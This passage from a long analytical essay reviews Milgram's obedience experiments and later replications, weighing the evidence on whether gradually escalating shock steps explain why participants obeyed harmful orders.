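Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, tried to fill this gap with an experiment published in 2016 as *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks*. They used Burger's shortened version of the procedure, which ends at the tenth switch (150 volts). If Gilbert was right about small steps, people who had to press the 150-volt switch straight away should have refused more often than people who worked up to it.

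Grzyb and Doliński's 2016 experiment did not confirm the foot-in-the-door explanation, and they cited it in 2017 when they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated that explanation. In 2020 they reported two more studies of Gilbert's hypothesis, which also seem to have given it no support.

How large an effect a null result can rule out depends on the size of the groups. In other ten-switch experiments by the same researchers, each group had 20 or 40 people, and about 90% of those in the standard procedure pressed all ten switches. If 36 of 40 people completed the gradual sequence, the difference would be statistically significant only if 28 or fewer of another 40 pressed the 150-volt switch on its own. In groups of 20, with 18 completing the sequence, the threshold would be 11 or fewer.

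Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, is therefore low unless the effect is large. With 40 people per group, power reaches 80% only if removing the steps cuts the true obedience rate from 90% to about 60%. Detecting a cut from 90% to 80% with the same power would take about 200 people per group. Grzyb told Sankowska-Nazarewicz, in an interview in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, that about 700 people had taken part in the whole Polish programme, across 15 variations. Comparing two such groups would have needed more than half of them.

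*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a later experiment in which some participants taught the learner the material before testing him. Nine of the 40 who taught him refused to go all the way to 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. With groups this small, the difference wasn't significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight rise in obedience to a fall of 28 percentage points.

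Large effects do show up in the ten-switch procedure, though. In another Polish variation, the experimenter told the teacher and the learner that their answers to a short questionnaire matched almost perfectly. Grzyb told Sankowska-Nazarewicz that about half of the teachers then refused to go on. If the small steps made most people willing to go as far as 150 volts, removing them should have had an effect at least that large. A null result in groups of 40 would be good evidence against that claim, but it wouldn't rule out the steps having a smaller effect.

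Comparing one shock with ten also changes what people hear and how many chances they have to leave. In the procedure that Grzyb and Doliński described in 2017, the learner grunted at the first shocks and then cried out more and more loudly. Someone who climbs to 150 volts hears nine of these reactions before the last switch and has nine earlier chances to leave, while someone who starts at 150 volts has heard nothing. All five people who refused in the 2017 experiment stopped before the tenth switch, one at the fourth, one at the seventh and three at the eighth. The steps might make people more willing while the cries make them less willing, so similar obedience rates wouldn't rule out either effect.

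The technique may also be weak where they tested it. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's study, reports that starting with a small favour worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland. Later research has never found an effect as large as the original. A null result from Poland might therefore show only that Poles respond little to small first requests, but this is a poor defence of Gilbert's explanation because Polish participants were highly obedient anyway.

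A 150-volt shock is only a third of the way up the scale, and someone who starts there has not yet overridden the learner's demand to be let out. If most people will give that shock without giving smaller ones first, they don't need small steps to hurt a stranger on a scientist's instructions. They might still refuse to start with a switch marked "XXX". Gilbert's hypothesis is most plausible at the highest voltages, where an ethics committee is unlikely to let anyone test it.

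### The same scale without the instruction

Milgram did test the opposite change. He kept the shock scale but removed the instruction to move up it, which shows whether people increase the shocks on their own.

In the free-choice version, the experimenter told the teacher that he could use any switch on any trial, including the highest and the lowest. There were 30 trials, so a teacher who went up one switch each time would have finished at 450 volts. According to Milgram, the average shock was below 60 volts, and 28 of the 40 teachers never went above 75, where the learner first grunted. Only two went past 150, where he first protested loudly, and one of them reached 450.

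When teachers could choose the shock level themselves, most climbed no more than four switches from the bottom over 30 trials, although each further switch added only 15 volts and nobody would have objected to a stronger shock. This is strong evidence that small steps alone don't make people drift toward higher shocks. It also makes it hard to argue that the men in the standard procedure wanted to hurt the learner and needed only an excuse.

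But the free-choice version removed all pressure to go up, so it can't separate the effect of the experimenter's instruction from the effect of anyone at all calling for more. In five other conditions, someone else called for the increases or the experimenter was out of the room. The counts in the table come from Haslam and colleagues, and the voice-feedback version is included for comparison.

| Condition | Who called for higher shocks | Was the experimenter in the room? | Reached 450 volts |
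|---|---|---|---|
| Voice feedback | The experimenter | Yes | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Teacher in charge | A peer the experimenter had put in charge | No | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Authority from afar | The experimenter, in recorded instructions | No | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| No experimenter | The experimenter, before he left | No | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Peer authority | A peer, on his own initiative | No | 4 of 20 (20%) |
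| Group choice | Two peers, by bidding higher | Yes | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Free choice | Nobody | Yes | 1 of 40 (3%) |

In the group-choice version, three teachers each proposed a shock level, and the learner received the lowest of the three. Two of the teachers were actors who bid first and always proposed a higher level than before. The real participant could hold the shock down by bidding low, and 33 of the 40 did so at some point. The other seven went up to 450 volts, compared with one in the free-choice version. The actors' example may therefore have had some influence, but with groups of this size the difference just misses statistical significance.

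The peer-authority version is a better test of small steps because it kept the gradual increase in shocks. The experimenter left the room without saying which shocks to use. An actor posing as another volunteer then suggested, as if he had just thought of it, going up one switch after each mistake, and he kept urging the participant to do it. Participants faced the same 15-volt increases as in the standard procedure, but only four of 20 went to the end.

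The teacher-in-charge version makes it less likely that they stopped only because the experimenter had gone. The experimenter left in that version too, and a peer called for the increases, but the experimenter had first given the peer authority to set the levels. Eleven of 20 went to 450 volts. The difference between four and 11 is only just statistically significant, and Milgram didn't randomly assign people to the two versions at the same time. Still, this comparison is about as close as his data come to holding the steps constant and changing only whose authority backed them.

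### When the experimenter left the room

In the no-experimenter and authority-from-afar versions, teachers were still supposed to go up one switch at a time, but nobody was there to see whether they did. Across both versions, 24 of 80 teachers (30%) reached 450 volts, about half the rate in the voice-feedback version.

Milgram reported that after the experimenter left the room, some teachers kept pressing the lowest switch while telling the experimenter by telephone that they were raising the shocks as instructed. The steps were just as small, but these teachers evidently did not want to take them or to admit this to the experimenter.

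Their behaviour fits an explanation that Grzyb and Dolinski discuss in their 2025 paper, that people fear a face-to-face confrontation more than they feel bound to obey. In the standard procedure, the only way to stop is to defy the experimenter openly. In the free-choice version, a teacher can press the 15-volt switch 30 times and still be cooperating fully. Grzyb and Dolinski report that full obedience averaged about 11% in the conditions where people could stop without a clash, and 55% where they couldn't. The conditions were sorted this way after the results were known, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

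If this explanation is right, the instruction to give stronger shocks may have worked mainly by making it defiant to refuse. The free-choice result then doesn't show that teachers were waiting to be told to go up. Either way, the small size of the steps did not make teachers increase the shocks.

A modern experiment with random assignment supports the idea that the experimenter's presence increases obedience. Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, placed the experimenter and the learner either in the participant's room or elsewhere, with 40 people in each of the four combinations. According to SWPS University, 69 of 80 people pressed all ten switches when the experimenter was in the room, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere. This gap of about 12 percentage points is much smaller than in Milgram's data, which may be because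 the session ended at 150 volts, and many of Milgram's teachers who eventually stopped would have passed that point.

### Fourteen factors at once

Comparing Milgram's conditions two at a time is risky because most had only 40 people and some had 20. Haslam and colleagues instead pooled 21 conditions, described each by 14 factors, and used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of full obedience while holding the others constant.

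Eight of the 14 factors had a significant effect. One was the learner's distance from the teacher, which had four levels. The table shows the other seven. The last column gives the regression coefficients as changes in the odds, so "÷16" means that the odds of full obedience were one-sixteenth as high.

| Factor | Full obedience where present | Full obedience elsewhere | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
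| No direction from the experimenter to increase the shocks | 12% | 49% | ÷16 |
| Other teachers refused to continue | 10% | 46% | ÷12 |
| Somebody else pressed the switches | 93% | 41% | ×9 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 15% | 44% | ÷8 |
| Two experimenters contradicted each other | 20% | 44% | ÷7 |
| A peer took over the experimenter's role | 38% | 44% | ×4 |
| The experimenter was out of the room | 33% | 46% | ÷3 |

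The absence of a direction to increase the shocks had the largest effect. It divided the odds of full obedience by 16, which would lower a rate of 65% to about 10%. The remaining six factors had no significant effect: the learner's heart trouble, his proviso about leaving, the teacher's sex, the number of experimenters, the move from Yale to Bridgeport, and pressure from other teachers to obey, which only just missed significance.

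The regression can't show that the instruction mattered more than the steps, because step size was not among its 14 factors. Every condition used the same generator, so step size never varied and the regression could not have estimated its effect, however large. The conditions in the table's first row, with a 49% rate, all combined an instruction with small steps, so the steps may have contributed to every case of obedience there.

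The estimated factor of 16 for the missing direction is also less precise than it looks. It is based on the free-choice, group-choice and peer-authority versions, in which 12 of 100 people obeyed fully. These versions differed from the standard procedure in several ways, and the 14 factors cover only some of those differences. For example, none of them covers whether a teacher could avoid high shocks without defying anyone.

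Oddly, putting a peer in the experimenter's role appeared to increase obedience in the model, although the raw rate was slightly lower. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlap between the factors. Only two conditions had a peer in charge, and one of them also lacked the direction to increase. The model attributes that condition's low rate mostly to the missing direction, which makes the peer look more effective. If the peer's low standing explains more of that low rate, the estimate for the missing direction is too high.

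Four of the other effects in the table each depend on a single condition, so the model can't separate the named factor from anything else unusual about that condition. Haslam and colleagues also had no measure of whether participants believed the shocks were real or how far the experimenter departed from his script. Even so, the gap between 12% and 49% is too large to be due to chance, and it doesn't depend on the details of the model.

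### Orders without a rising scale

If people obeyed harmful orders only when the harm grew gradually, they should refuse when it stays at one level. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has run many experiments using real shocks at a fixed level.

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, recruited 180 volunteers in pairs. In each pair, one person could give the other a mildly painful shock on the hand, and they swapped roles halfway through. Caspar first set the shock strength for each person at a level they found painful but tolerable. The person at the buttons heard 96 orders over headphones, 64 to give a shock and 32 not to, and could see the other person's hand twitch on a screen. The shock strength did not rise from order to order.

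The 120 people who also did a free-choice round gave a shock 68% of the time when ordered to and 32% of the time when the choice was theirs. Orders roughly doubled the rate without any escalation.

How often participants refused depended heavily on what else they had been told or offered. They refused 20% of the orders to shock when Caspar gave a scientific reason for the task and 43% when she gave none. Paying five cents per shock lowered refusals from 45% to 25%. In all, 108 of the 180 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed at least some orders.

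She had designed this experiment to produce disobedience because her earlier ones had produced almost none, even though their shocks did not increase in steps. Of about 800 volunteers in those studies, 27 disobeyed, 21 of them by refusing to shock someone.

Caspar included so many orders to shock partly because she assumed that the more often people had to hurt someone, the more willing they would become to refuse. This is the opposite of the idea that each shock commits a person to the next. Her assumption is not a finding, but repetition could push people either way.

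Caspar's volunteers had much less reason to refuse than Milgram's. They knew that the shocks were tolerable, and the other person had agreed to them and would get a turn giving them. Nobody screamed or fell silent. The high obedience here shows that people will follow orders to cause mild pain without gradual escalation, but it is weak evidence about whether they would give a seemingly dangerous shock to a man begging to be released.

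Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, asked for something harder to undo. They told participants to grind up coffee beans, then a paper crane, and then seven live beetles, one at a time. A hidden compartment in the machine kept the beetles safe, but the participants didn't know this. The experimenter just gave one group the instructions, but reminded the other group that the decision was theirs.

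In the first group, 22 of 23 people went through with killing the beetles, compared with 7 of 22 in the second. Both groups had received the same harmless requests beforehand, and all but one person had destroyed both the beans and the crane. If complying with those requests had been enough to make people kill the beetles, the second group should have killed them too.

The move from a paper crane to a living animal is also a qualitative breakpoint, and it barely slowed the first group. So a firm demand can get people to make a large jump, at least when the victim is an insect. The experiment was small, and the recruitment notice had warned that participants would handle live bugs, which may have deterred the people most likely to object.

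### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful?

The small steps were not enough to produce obedience. Teachers who could choose the shock level mostly stayed near the bottom of the range. When an ordinary volunteer urged other teachers to go up one switch at a time, 16 of 20 stopped before the end, so the first group did not stay low only because nobody had suggested going up.

Small steps are also not necessary for obedience to harmful orders in general. People in Caspar's experiments gave hundreds of painful shocks at a constant level, and nearly everyone Götz and colleagues told to kill beetles did so. The harm in these experiments was either mild or done to insects, so they don't show whether small steps are necessary for something as extreme as 450 volts.

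That leaves the possibility that small steps help an authority get more than it could by asking outright. The free-choice and peer-authority results aren't evidence against this, because authority and small steps could both be necessary. Suppose people raise the shocks only when a legitimate authority tells them to, but refuse if he asks for too much at once. Removing the authority would then cut obedience sharply, as it did, and so would removing the steps.

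Testing whether the small steps caused the obedience requires a comparison that keeps the authority and removes the steps. The 2016 experiment made this comparison up to 150 volts and did not confirm that the steps increased obedience. They therefore seem unlikely to have a very large effect over the first third of the scale, though a moderate one is still possible. For the remaining two-thirds, there is only Burger's guess that few people would have pressed the 450-volt switch first. Nobody has tested this guess, but it is plausible, and if it is right, Milgram could not have got 65% of people to 450 volts without the steps.

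## What do the partial replications show?

For decades, ethics rules have stopped researchers from taking unsuspecting people all the way up Milgram's shock scale. To repeat his experiment, researchers have had to end it early, replace the learner with a computer-generated figure, or hire actors as participants. Most of the results concern whether people would still obey, but one experiment also accidentally tested the effect of increasing the shocks in small steps.

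### Burger's experiment

When a television producer asked Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, to replicate Milgram's experiment, he told her it couldn't be done. He later found a way, which was to stop at 150 volts. In Milgram's heart-trouble version, 79% of the teachers who went past that point had gone on to the end, so Burger could spare people the worst of the experience and still estimate what they would have done. He ran the experiment in 2006 with 70 adults, and *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) reports the results.

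Burger copied the heart-trouble version closely, down to the word list and the experimenter's lab coat. He also added safeguards, which he describes in an earlier article also called *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2007). In a first phone interview, he rejected about 30% of volunteers because of psychiatric problems, past trauma, trouble with alcohol or drugs, or a medical condition that stress might affect. Clinical psychologists then interviewed the rest for about half an hour each and turned away more than 38%. These two stages alone would remove about 57% of volunteers, and Burger also excluded people who had heard of Milgram's studies.

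Burger told the remaining participants at least three times, twice in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked and keep their $50. He gave them a 15-volt sample shock; Milgram had used 45 volts. The experimenter was a clinical psychologist who had instructions to end the session if he saw signs of excessive stress. Each session stopped once the participant heard the learner's demand at 150 volts and either refused to continue or showed that he or she would go on. Within seconds, the learner walked in to show that he was fine.

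Forty people went through this procedure. The other 30 first watched someone else refuse to continue.

| | Burger, standard procedure | Burger, refusing model | Milgram, heart-trouble version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at 150 volts or earlier | 12 of 40 | 11 of 30 | 7 of 40 |
| Willing to go past 150 volts | 28 of 40 (70%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

Alan Elms was Milgram's research assistant in the summer of 1961 and watched about 100 of the original sessions. He had hoped for a much lower figure, because he thought people might have learned something from the civil rights movement, government deception and the publicity about Milgram's results. But in *Obedience Lite* he concedes that the difference between 70% and 82.5% is nowhere near statistically significant. If obedience hadn't changed at all, samples of this size would still differ by at least that much about 29% of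 the time.

These figures are compatible with anything from a fall in obedience of about 31 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so they aren't evidence that nothing has changed. Burger's result rules out the idea that nearly all modern Americans would walk out at the first protest, but it doesn't show whether they have become somewhat more defiant.

Men and women obeyed at about the same rate. Burger also used questionnaires to measure participants' empathic concern, which is roughly how much they feel for people in trouble, and their desire for control over events. People with more empathic concern showed reluctance earlier but were no more likely to refuse. People with a stronger desire for control were more likely to refuse in the standard procedure, but not in the version where they first watched someone else refuse. Only 12 people in the standard group refused, so neither result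 is secure.

A later analysis of what participants said during the sessions found a much larger difference. According to Burger, 66.7% of those who stopped had made at least one remark suggesting that they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12.2% of those who continued. We can't tell from the remarks whether feeling responsible made people stop, because someone who has already half decided to stop also has more reason to say such things.

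Elms had found something similar when he brought 40 of Milgram's participants, half of whom had obeyed fully and half of whom had refused, back to Yale for interviews and personality tests. The two groups looked alike on most of the standard scales, but those who had refused scored higher on a measure of social responsibility, and those who had obeyed were more authoritarian. He had picked people who obeyed when it was easiest to refuse and people who refused when it was easiest to obey, so these differences are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary sample.

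### From 150 volts to 450

To estimate how many of his participants would have reached 450 volts, one can multiply the share who were willing to pass 150 by the share of Milgram's participants who finished after passing it:

70% × 79% ≈ 55%

That estimate is ten percentage points below Milgram's 65%, but both factors come from small groups. Allowing for sampling error in each, the estimate could be from about 42% to 72%.

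The multiplication also assumes that Burger's 28 willing participants were like Milgram's 33, which is a bigger problem than sampling error. Milgram's had pressed the next switch, while Burger's had only shown that they would carry on, and a few might have balked before pressing it. Burger had also screened out the people most likely to find the later screams unbearable, so those who remained might have gone further than Milgram's did. But he had told them three times that they could leave, and they might have remembered this once the learner started screaming.

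A further assumption is that 150 volts would be a turning point regardless of what else happened in the experiment. In Milgram's remote version, where the learner said nothing at that switch, all 40 teachers went past it and 26 finished, so passing 150 volts didn't help predict who would go to the end. It was informative in the heart-trouble version because the learner demanded to be let out at that point, but the 79% still depends on what happened later. In another version, where two fellow teachers rebelled, several participants went past 150 volts and then stopped at 210. It would therefore be unwise to apply the 79% to Burger's other group, who had seen someone refuse.

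The estimate does not help show what effect the small steps had. The last 20 switches rose in 15-volt steps for Milgram's 33 teachers, so the 79% already includes any effect of those steps. Using that figure to estimate what Burger's participants would have done assumes that the steps would have affected them in the same way.

### What Elms and Miller objected to

*American Psychologist* published Burger's article with comments from other researchers. Elms argued that Burger had replicated the least interesting part of the experiment. Milgram's work was disturbing because people sweated and trembled but went on hurting a man who was screaming or had gone silent, and most of that happened after 150 volts. Elms compared Burger's procedure to earlier studies in which students obeyed experimenters who told them to eat bitter crackers, which nobody had used to draw lessons about massacres.

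He also pointed out that although Packer's analysis found people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, about 63% of those who disobeyed across the eight conditions Packer examined did so at some other voltage. A study that uses the 150-volt procedure therefore misses many of these refusals.

Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, was more sympathetic. He found the choice of 150 volts convincing and would have kept the early stop, but with far less screening. If stopping early spares people the stress, he argued, there is little reason to also reject more than half of the volunteers for fear that they can't cope with it. He also complained that Burger had reported nothing about how upset his participants were. Milgram regarded the tension in his own participants as his second main finding, because it showed that people went on obeying while hating what they did.

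Miller suggests that obedience low on the scale may differ in kind from obedience near the top. People who give weak shocks may simply be willing to do so, and the changes in self-image and the excuses that escalation supposedly produces may not have started yet. If so, the 150-volt procedure ends too early to detect them. Deciding to go past the learner's first demand needs justifying, but the session stops as soon as the participant makes that decision.

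Elms gave three reasons to think Burger's 70% is too high. Burger had excluded people who knew about Milgram and might have recognised what was going on, as well as people who seemed likely to get upset and might have been quicker to refuse. The 15-volt sample shock, which Elms describes as a slight tickle, may also have suggested that the machine was harmless. But the repeated reminders that people could leave presumably lowered the figure, and nobody knows by how much. Miller wondered how participants could reconcile those reminders with the fourth prod, in which the experimenter told them they had no choice.

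Burger had anticipated some of this in his 2007 article, where he accepted that each safeguard "came with a methodological price" and gave the screening and the reminders as examples. But in 2009 he wrote that he was "as confident as a psychology researcher can ever be" that his findings could be compared with Milgram's, and in 2011 he still called his estimates for the rest of the scale reasonable.

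Burger's results support the modest claim that many people will still override a man's demand to be let out. In his study 70% were willing to, and no plausible bias from the screening could have raised that figure from just a handful. The results don't establish the claim in most headlines, that obedience has barely changed since Milgram. Some biases would raise the rate and others would lower it, and nobody has measured any of them, so the closeness of 70% to Milgram's 82.5% may be partly luck.

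### The people who skipped the first six switches

Burger designed his second condition to make refusing easier. Participants sat beside another supposed volunteer, who began as the teacher, grew hesitant, and quietly declined to go beyond 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the real participant to take over. Burger expected many to follow the example, because only 4 of 40 of Milgram's participants had gone to the end after seeing two colleagues rebel. But 19 of 30 were willing to go past 150 volts, a proportion not significantly different from the 28 of 40 in the standard procedure.

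Miller suggested that the example of refusal was too weak. Burger had used one rebel instead of two, the refusal was undramatic, and it came before the participant had done anything. Burger thought that seeing ten out of ten people refuse would have made the message clearer. The timing also matters, because Milgram's first rebel left just after the learner had demanded his release, so the participant heard two people object almost at once. Burger's rebel left when the learner had only grunted.

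This timing also reduced the number of shocks participants gave before the decision at 150 volts, which neither of them discussed. Participants who took over after 90 volts started at 105 volts and gave only four shocks before deciding whether to go past 150, compared with ten in the standard procedure. Both groups then heard the same demand at the same voltage, a comparison missing from Milgram's conditions.

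If giving small shocks commits people to giving larger ones, those who gave fewer should have refused more often. So should people who had just seen someone else refuse. Together, these two influences raised the refusal rate by only about 7 percentage points, from 30% to 37%. Unless something else about the condition made people more obedient, neither influence can have had a very large effect.

But the evidence is weak. With groups of 40 and 30, the true difference could be anything from a fall in obedience of almost 30 points to a rise of about 15. The participants had also watched someone else give the six smaller shocks. Seeing the procedure start harmlessly and rise evenly could have given them half of what Gilbert thought the early steps provide. The other mechanism could not have affected them, because they had given no earlier shocks that they might need to justify or draw conclusions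 about themselves from. So the result counts more against self-justification and self-perception as explanations for the first 150 volts than against the idea that a harmless start puts people at ease.

### Ninety per cent in Poland

In 2015, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues at SWPS University repeated the experiment using Burger's shortened procedure, with 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69. Of these participants, 90% pressed all ten switches. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017) concluded that obedience was about as high as in Milgram's day.

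The researchers also varied the sex of the learner. Doliński told Quartz, for *Researchers have replicated a notorious social experiment*, that they expected giving shocks to a woman to be the more serious breach of social norms. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman. But only about eight people refused in total, roughly six against two, so the researchers rightly drew no firm conclusion.

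The Polish team's 90% and Burger's 70% measure different things, so the higher figure isn't necessarily a stronger result. Burger counted people who were willing to continue after giving the 150-volt shock and hearing the learner demand to be let out. The Polish team counted people who gave the 150-volt shock, which comes before that demand in the heart-trouble version. As the table shows, few of Milgram's participants had refused by then.

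| Experiment | Gave the 150-volt shock | Went further |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram, remote version | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Milgram, heart-trouble version | 39 of 40 (98%) | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Poland, 2015 | 72 of 80 (90%) | Not tested |
| Poland, 2025, examiners | 36 of 40 (90%) | Not tested |
| Poland, 2025, teachers | 31 of 40 (78%) | Not tested |

On this comparison, the Polish participants were if anything a little more defiant than Milgram's. That may be because their learner showed pain sooner. In the script for the 2025 experiment, the learner grunts at the first three shocks and cries out in pain from the fourth, at 60 volts. Milgram's learner was silent until 75 volts and then only grunted for a while.

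In that experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski also removed the learner's last cry demanding his release, to make the session less stressful. The 2015 study probably left it out too. Live Science's *Infamous 1960s Study Repeated* describes recorded screams that became more intense but mentions no demand to stop, and after the last switch the experimenter asked whether the participant thought it hurt. This evidence is not conclusive, because a news report could easily omit one line of a script.

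Without the demand, the procedure loses both the point at which Milgram's participants were most likely to refuse and the reason for stopping at the tenth switch. Smith (2017), in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*, explains that the researchers treated people who pressed that switch as likely to have gone all the way. But without the demand, pressing it predicts later behavior no better than it did in the remote version. We therefore can't multiply 90% by 79% and conclude that 71% of Poles would go to 450 volts.

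Removing the breakpoint can make sense if the aim is to study small steps. In the Polish procedure, both the shocks and the cries increase gradually, so no step stands out as different in kind. Gilbert would expect people to keep going, and they did. But they would also have kept going if the steps were irrelevant and most people were willing to give a stranger 150 volts because a professor asked them to. Grzyb and Dolinski's earlier experiment with a single 150-volt shock compared these explanations directly and didn't confirm Gilbert's.

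Grzyb told IBTimes UK, in *Would you unwillingly deliver a painful electric shock to another person*, that most of the participants had wanted to stop, but "they just pressed the next switch and the next one". If that is right, the conflict Miller found missing from Burger's report can appear well before 450 volts.

### Teaching before testing

Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 experiment started from the observation that Milgram's "teacher" tested and punished the learner but never taught him. Half of the participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, until he could answer quickly and without errors. The other half waited while he studied alone. All participants then received a 45-volt sample shock, like the one Milgram had used, before testing the learner with the shock generator.

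The experimenter had to use his prods significantly more often with those who had taught than with the examiners, although the difference in refusals was not significant. Half of those who had taught needed at least one prod, while most of the examiners needed none.

Grzyb and Dolinski regard the extra prods as a sign of disobedience that would have come out if the session had gone on longer. This is plausible, because Milgram's participants who resisted early were more likely to refuse eventually. But the counts of prods and refusals overlap, because a person had to hold out through all four prods before the experimenter accepted a refusal. Nine refusals would therefore produce more prods than four, even if everyone else behaved identically. The teachers had also spent more time with the learner, which might have mattered more than the teaching. Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this, since participants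 in other studies had chatted with the learner beforehand and obeyed as usual, but they accept that only another experiment could rule it out.

In the 2025 Polish experiment, participants waited after each error for the experimenter to tell them which switch to press, whereas Milgram's teachers went up the scale by a rule they had heard at the start. This makes it even harder to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the experimenter asking for them. In another recent experiment, *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) changed the stated purpose from science to marketing but kept the learner and the shocks.

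### Shocking someone who isn't there

Another way to get around the ethical problem is to use a virtual learner and tell participants that she isn't real. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) put 34 people in a room whose walls were projection screens. A life-sized virtual woman answered their questions. After each wrong answer, they turned a dial up by one unit and pressed a button to give her a "shock", up to 20 shocks per session.

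Eleven participants saw the virtual woman only briefly at the start and then got her answers as text, without protests. All 11 gave all 20 shocks. The other 23 could see and hear her throughout, and 17 of them (74%) gave all 20. Slater and colleagues wanted to know whether people would respond to a virtual person as if she were real, not to measure obedience. To a surprising extent, participants did respond that way. When she stopped answering near the end, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds for those reading text. Their heart rates rose over the session, and 12 of the 23 said that they had wanted to stop.

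The virtual learner first shouted "Stop the experiment!" shortly before the sixth shock, but nobody in the published results stopped there. Three of the six who withdrew did so just before the last shock, after her head had slumped forward and she seemed to have passed out. The dial went up by one unit each time, so the size of the step can't explain why they stopped at that moment.

Her first demand had surprisingly little effect, given how many of Milgram's participants stopped at their learner's first demand. Perhaps people don't think that a virtual person has a right to leave. But Slater and colleagues dropped from the analysis one participant who stopped after only five shocks, about when she made the demand. Including this person lowers the share who gave every shock to 17 of 24 (71%), and one early refusal matters in a group that small. They also dropped someone who had decided in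 advance to leave early because she knew about Milgram's experiment. Among those who remained, knowing about the experiment made no significant difference to whether people wanted to stop, so Elms may have overestimated how much Burger gained by excluding people who knew about it.

In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues repeated the exercise with 40 male students and a virtual male student who wore their university's sweatshirt. This time the experimenter used only Milgram's first prod. If a participant still hesitated, she asked whether he wanted to quit, and ended the session if he said yes. Even so, only six quit, and the other 34 (85%) gave all 20 shocks.

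Most of those who stayed were apparently trying to help the learner avoid the next shock, although they knew he couldn't feel it. When they read out the possible answers, they stressed the right one more heavily than 20 other students who read the same words with no learner present.

These experiments reach the top of their scales, but their participants knew that nobody was being hurt, which gave them a strong reason to continue that Milgram's participants lacked. Some of Slater's participants said that they could continue only by reminding themselves of this. The completion rates of 74% and 85% are therefore poor estimates of how many people would harm a real person. The experiments do show that people can continue to take each new step even when they are visibly uncomfortable with it and have permission to leave.

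### Actors who didn't know the script

Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restored the most of the original procedure. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Haslam who worked on *Meta-Milgram*.) They rebuilt the laboratory and the shock generator and hired 14 professional actors. Each actor developed a character with a film director, then entered the laboratory as that character, knowing only that he or she had volunteered for a psychology experiment. The actors could use all 30 switches.

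Seven of the actors faced the heart-trouble version, and the other seven were spread over four more of Milgram's conditions. All 14 went to at least 195 volts, and their average maximum was 301 volts. Milgram's participants had averaged 345 volts in the matching conditions, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The actors tended to go further in the conditions where Milgram had found more obedience.

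When Milgram asked people how far they would go themselves, the average answer was about 146 volts. The actors went roughly twice as far and reported being tense, so being in the room seems to have affected them in a way that imagining it does not. This is some evidence against the objection that they were only guessing how their characters would behave, which would matter because guesses about this experiment are notoriously bad.

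The actors were still less obedient at the top of the scale than Milgram's participants. Nine of the 14 stopped when the experimenter told them that they had no choice, so at most five can have reached 450 volts, compared with the seven or eight expected from Milgram's rates in the same conditions. With so few people, this difference could be chance. Or it could be because actors on camera find a dramatic refusal more natural than a postal clerk would, or because a character with a carefully imagined life has firmer principles than most people. Since four of the five conditions had only one or two actors each, the match with Milgram's pattern across conditions is also fragile.

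### Everyone climbed the same ladder

The studies differed in who received the shocks (a hidden actor, a recording, a virtual woman or a virtual student), whether there was one prod or four, and whether participants could see the learner. But nearly all participants started at the lowest setting and went up one level at a time. High obedience in so many settings makes it less likely that Milgram's results were peculiar to New Haven in 1961. It can't show that the gradual steps caused the obedience, because hardly any studies removed them.

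Burger's procedure would allow a better test without any new ethical risk. Some participants could start at 15 volts and others at 120, and both groups would hear the learner's demand at 150. If earlier shocks commit people to later ones, the first group should be more willing to continue. This would be cleaner than Burger's accidental version, because nobody would watch another teacher refuse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in obedience from 70% to 50%, each group would need about 93 people, more than Burger tested altogether.

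That would still leave the upper two-thirds of the scale untested, where small steps are most likely to matter. A virtual learner might help, because an ethics committee has much less reason to object to a first shock at the highest setting if the participant knows that nobody will feel it. Even then, a refusal would be more informative than a shock, because people who refused to start at the top with a virtual learner would probably refuse with a real one, whereas people who agreed might have done so only because they knew she wasn't real.

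## What do the Yale recordings and files add?

Comparisons between Milgram's conditions assume that teachers in the same condition faced the same 30 steps. This assumption fits his published account, which describes a fixed task at each switch and four prods in a set order. But since the Yale archive of his private papers and audio tapes of the sessions opened in the mid-1990s, researchers have found that the sessions often departed from the script.

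The tapes record what teachers and the experimenter did between switches, which a list of break-off points leaves out. The papers include early sketches of the shock machine and a research proposal in which Milgram wondered whether people obey more when demands increase gradually.

### How Milgram arrived at 30 switches

An early sketch of the shock panel, from around 1960, had nine switches. Nestar Russell, who has studied Milgram's papers, reports in *Looking back* (2010) that the panel in Milgram's first research proposal had 10, the one his students built for the first pilot study had 12, and the final one had 30. In a second proposal, dated January 1961, Milgram asked whether someone trying to maximize obedience should reveal the worst demand at the outset, "or is compliance best extracted piecemeal?" Russell infers from the growing number of switches that Milgram came to favour the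 piecemeal approach.

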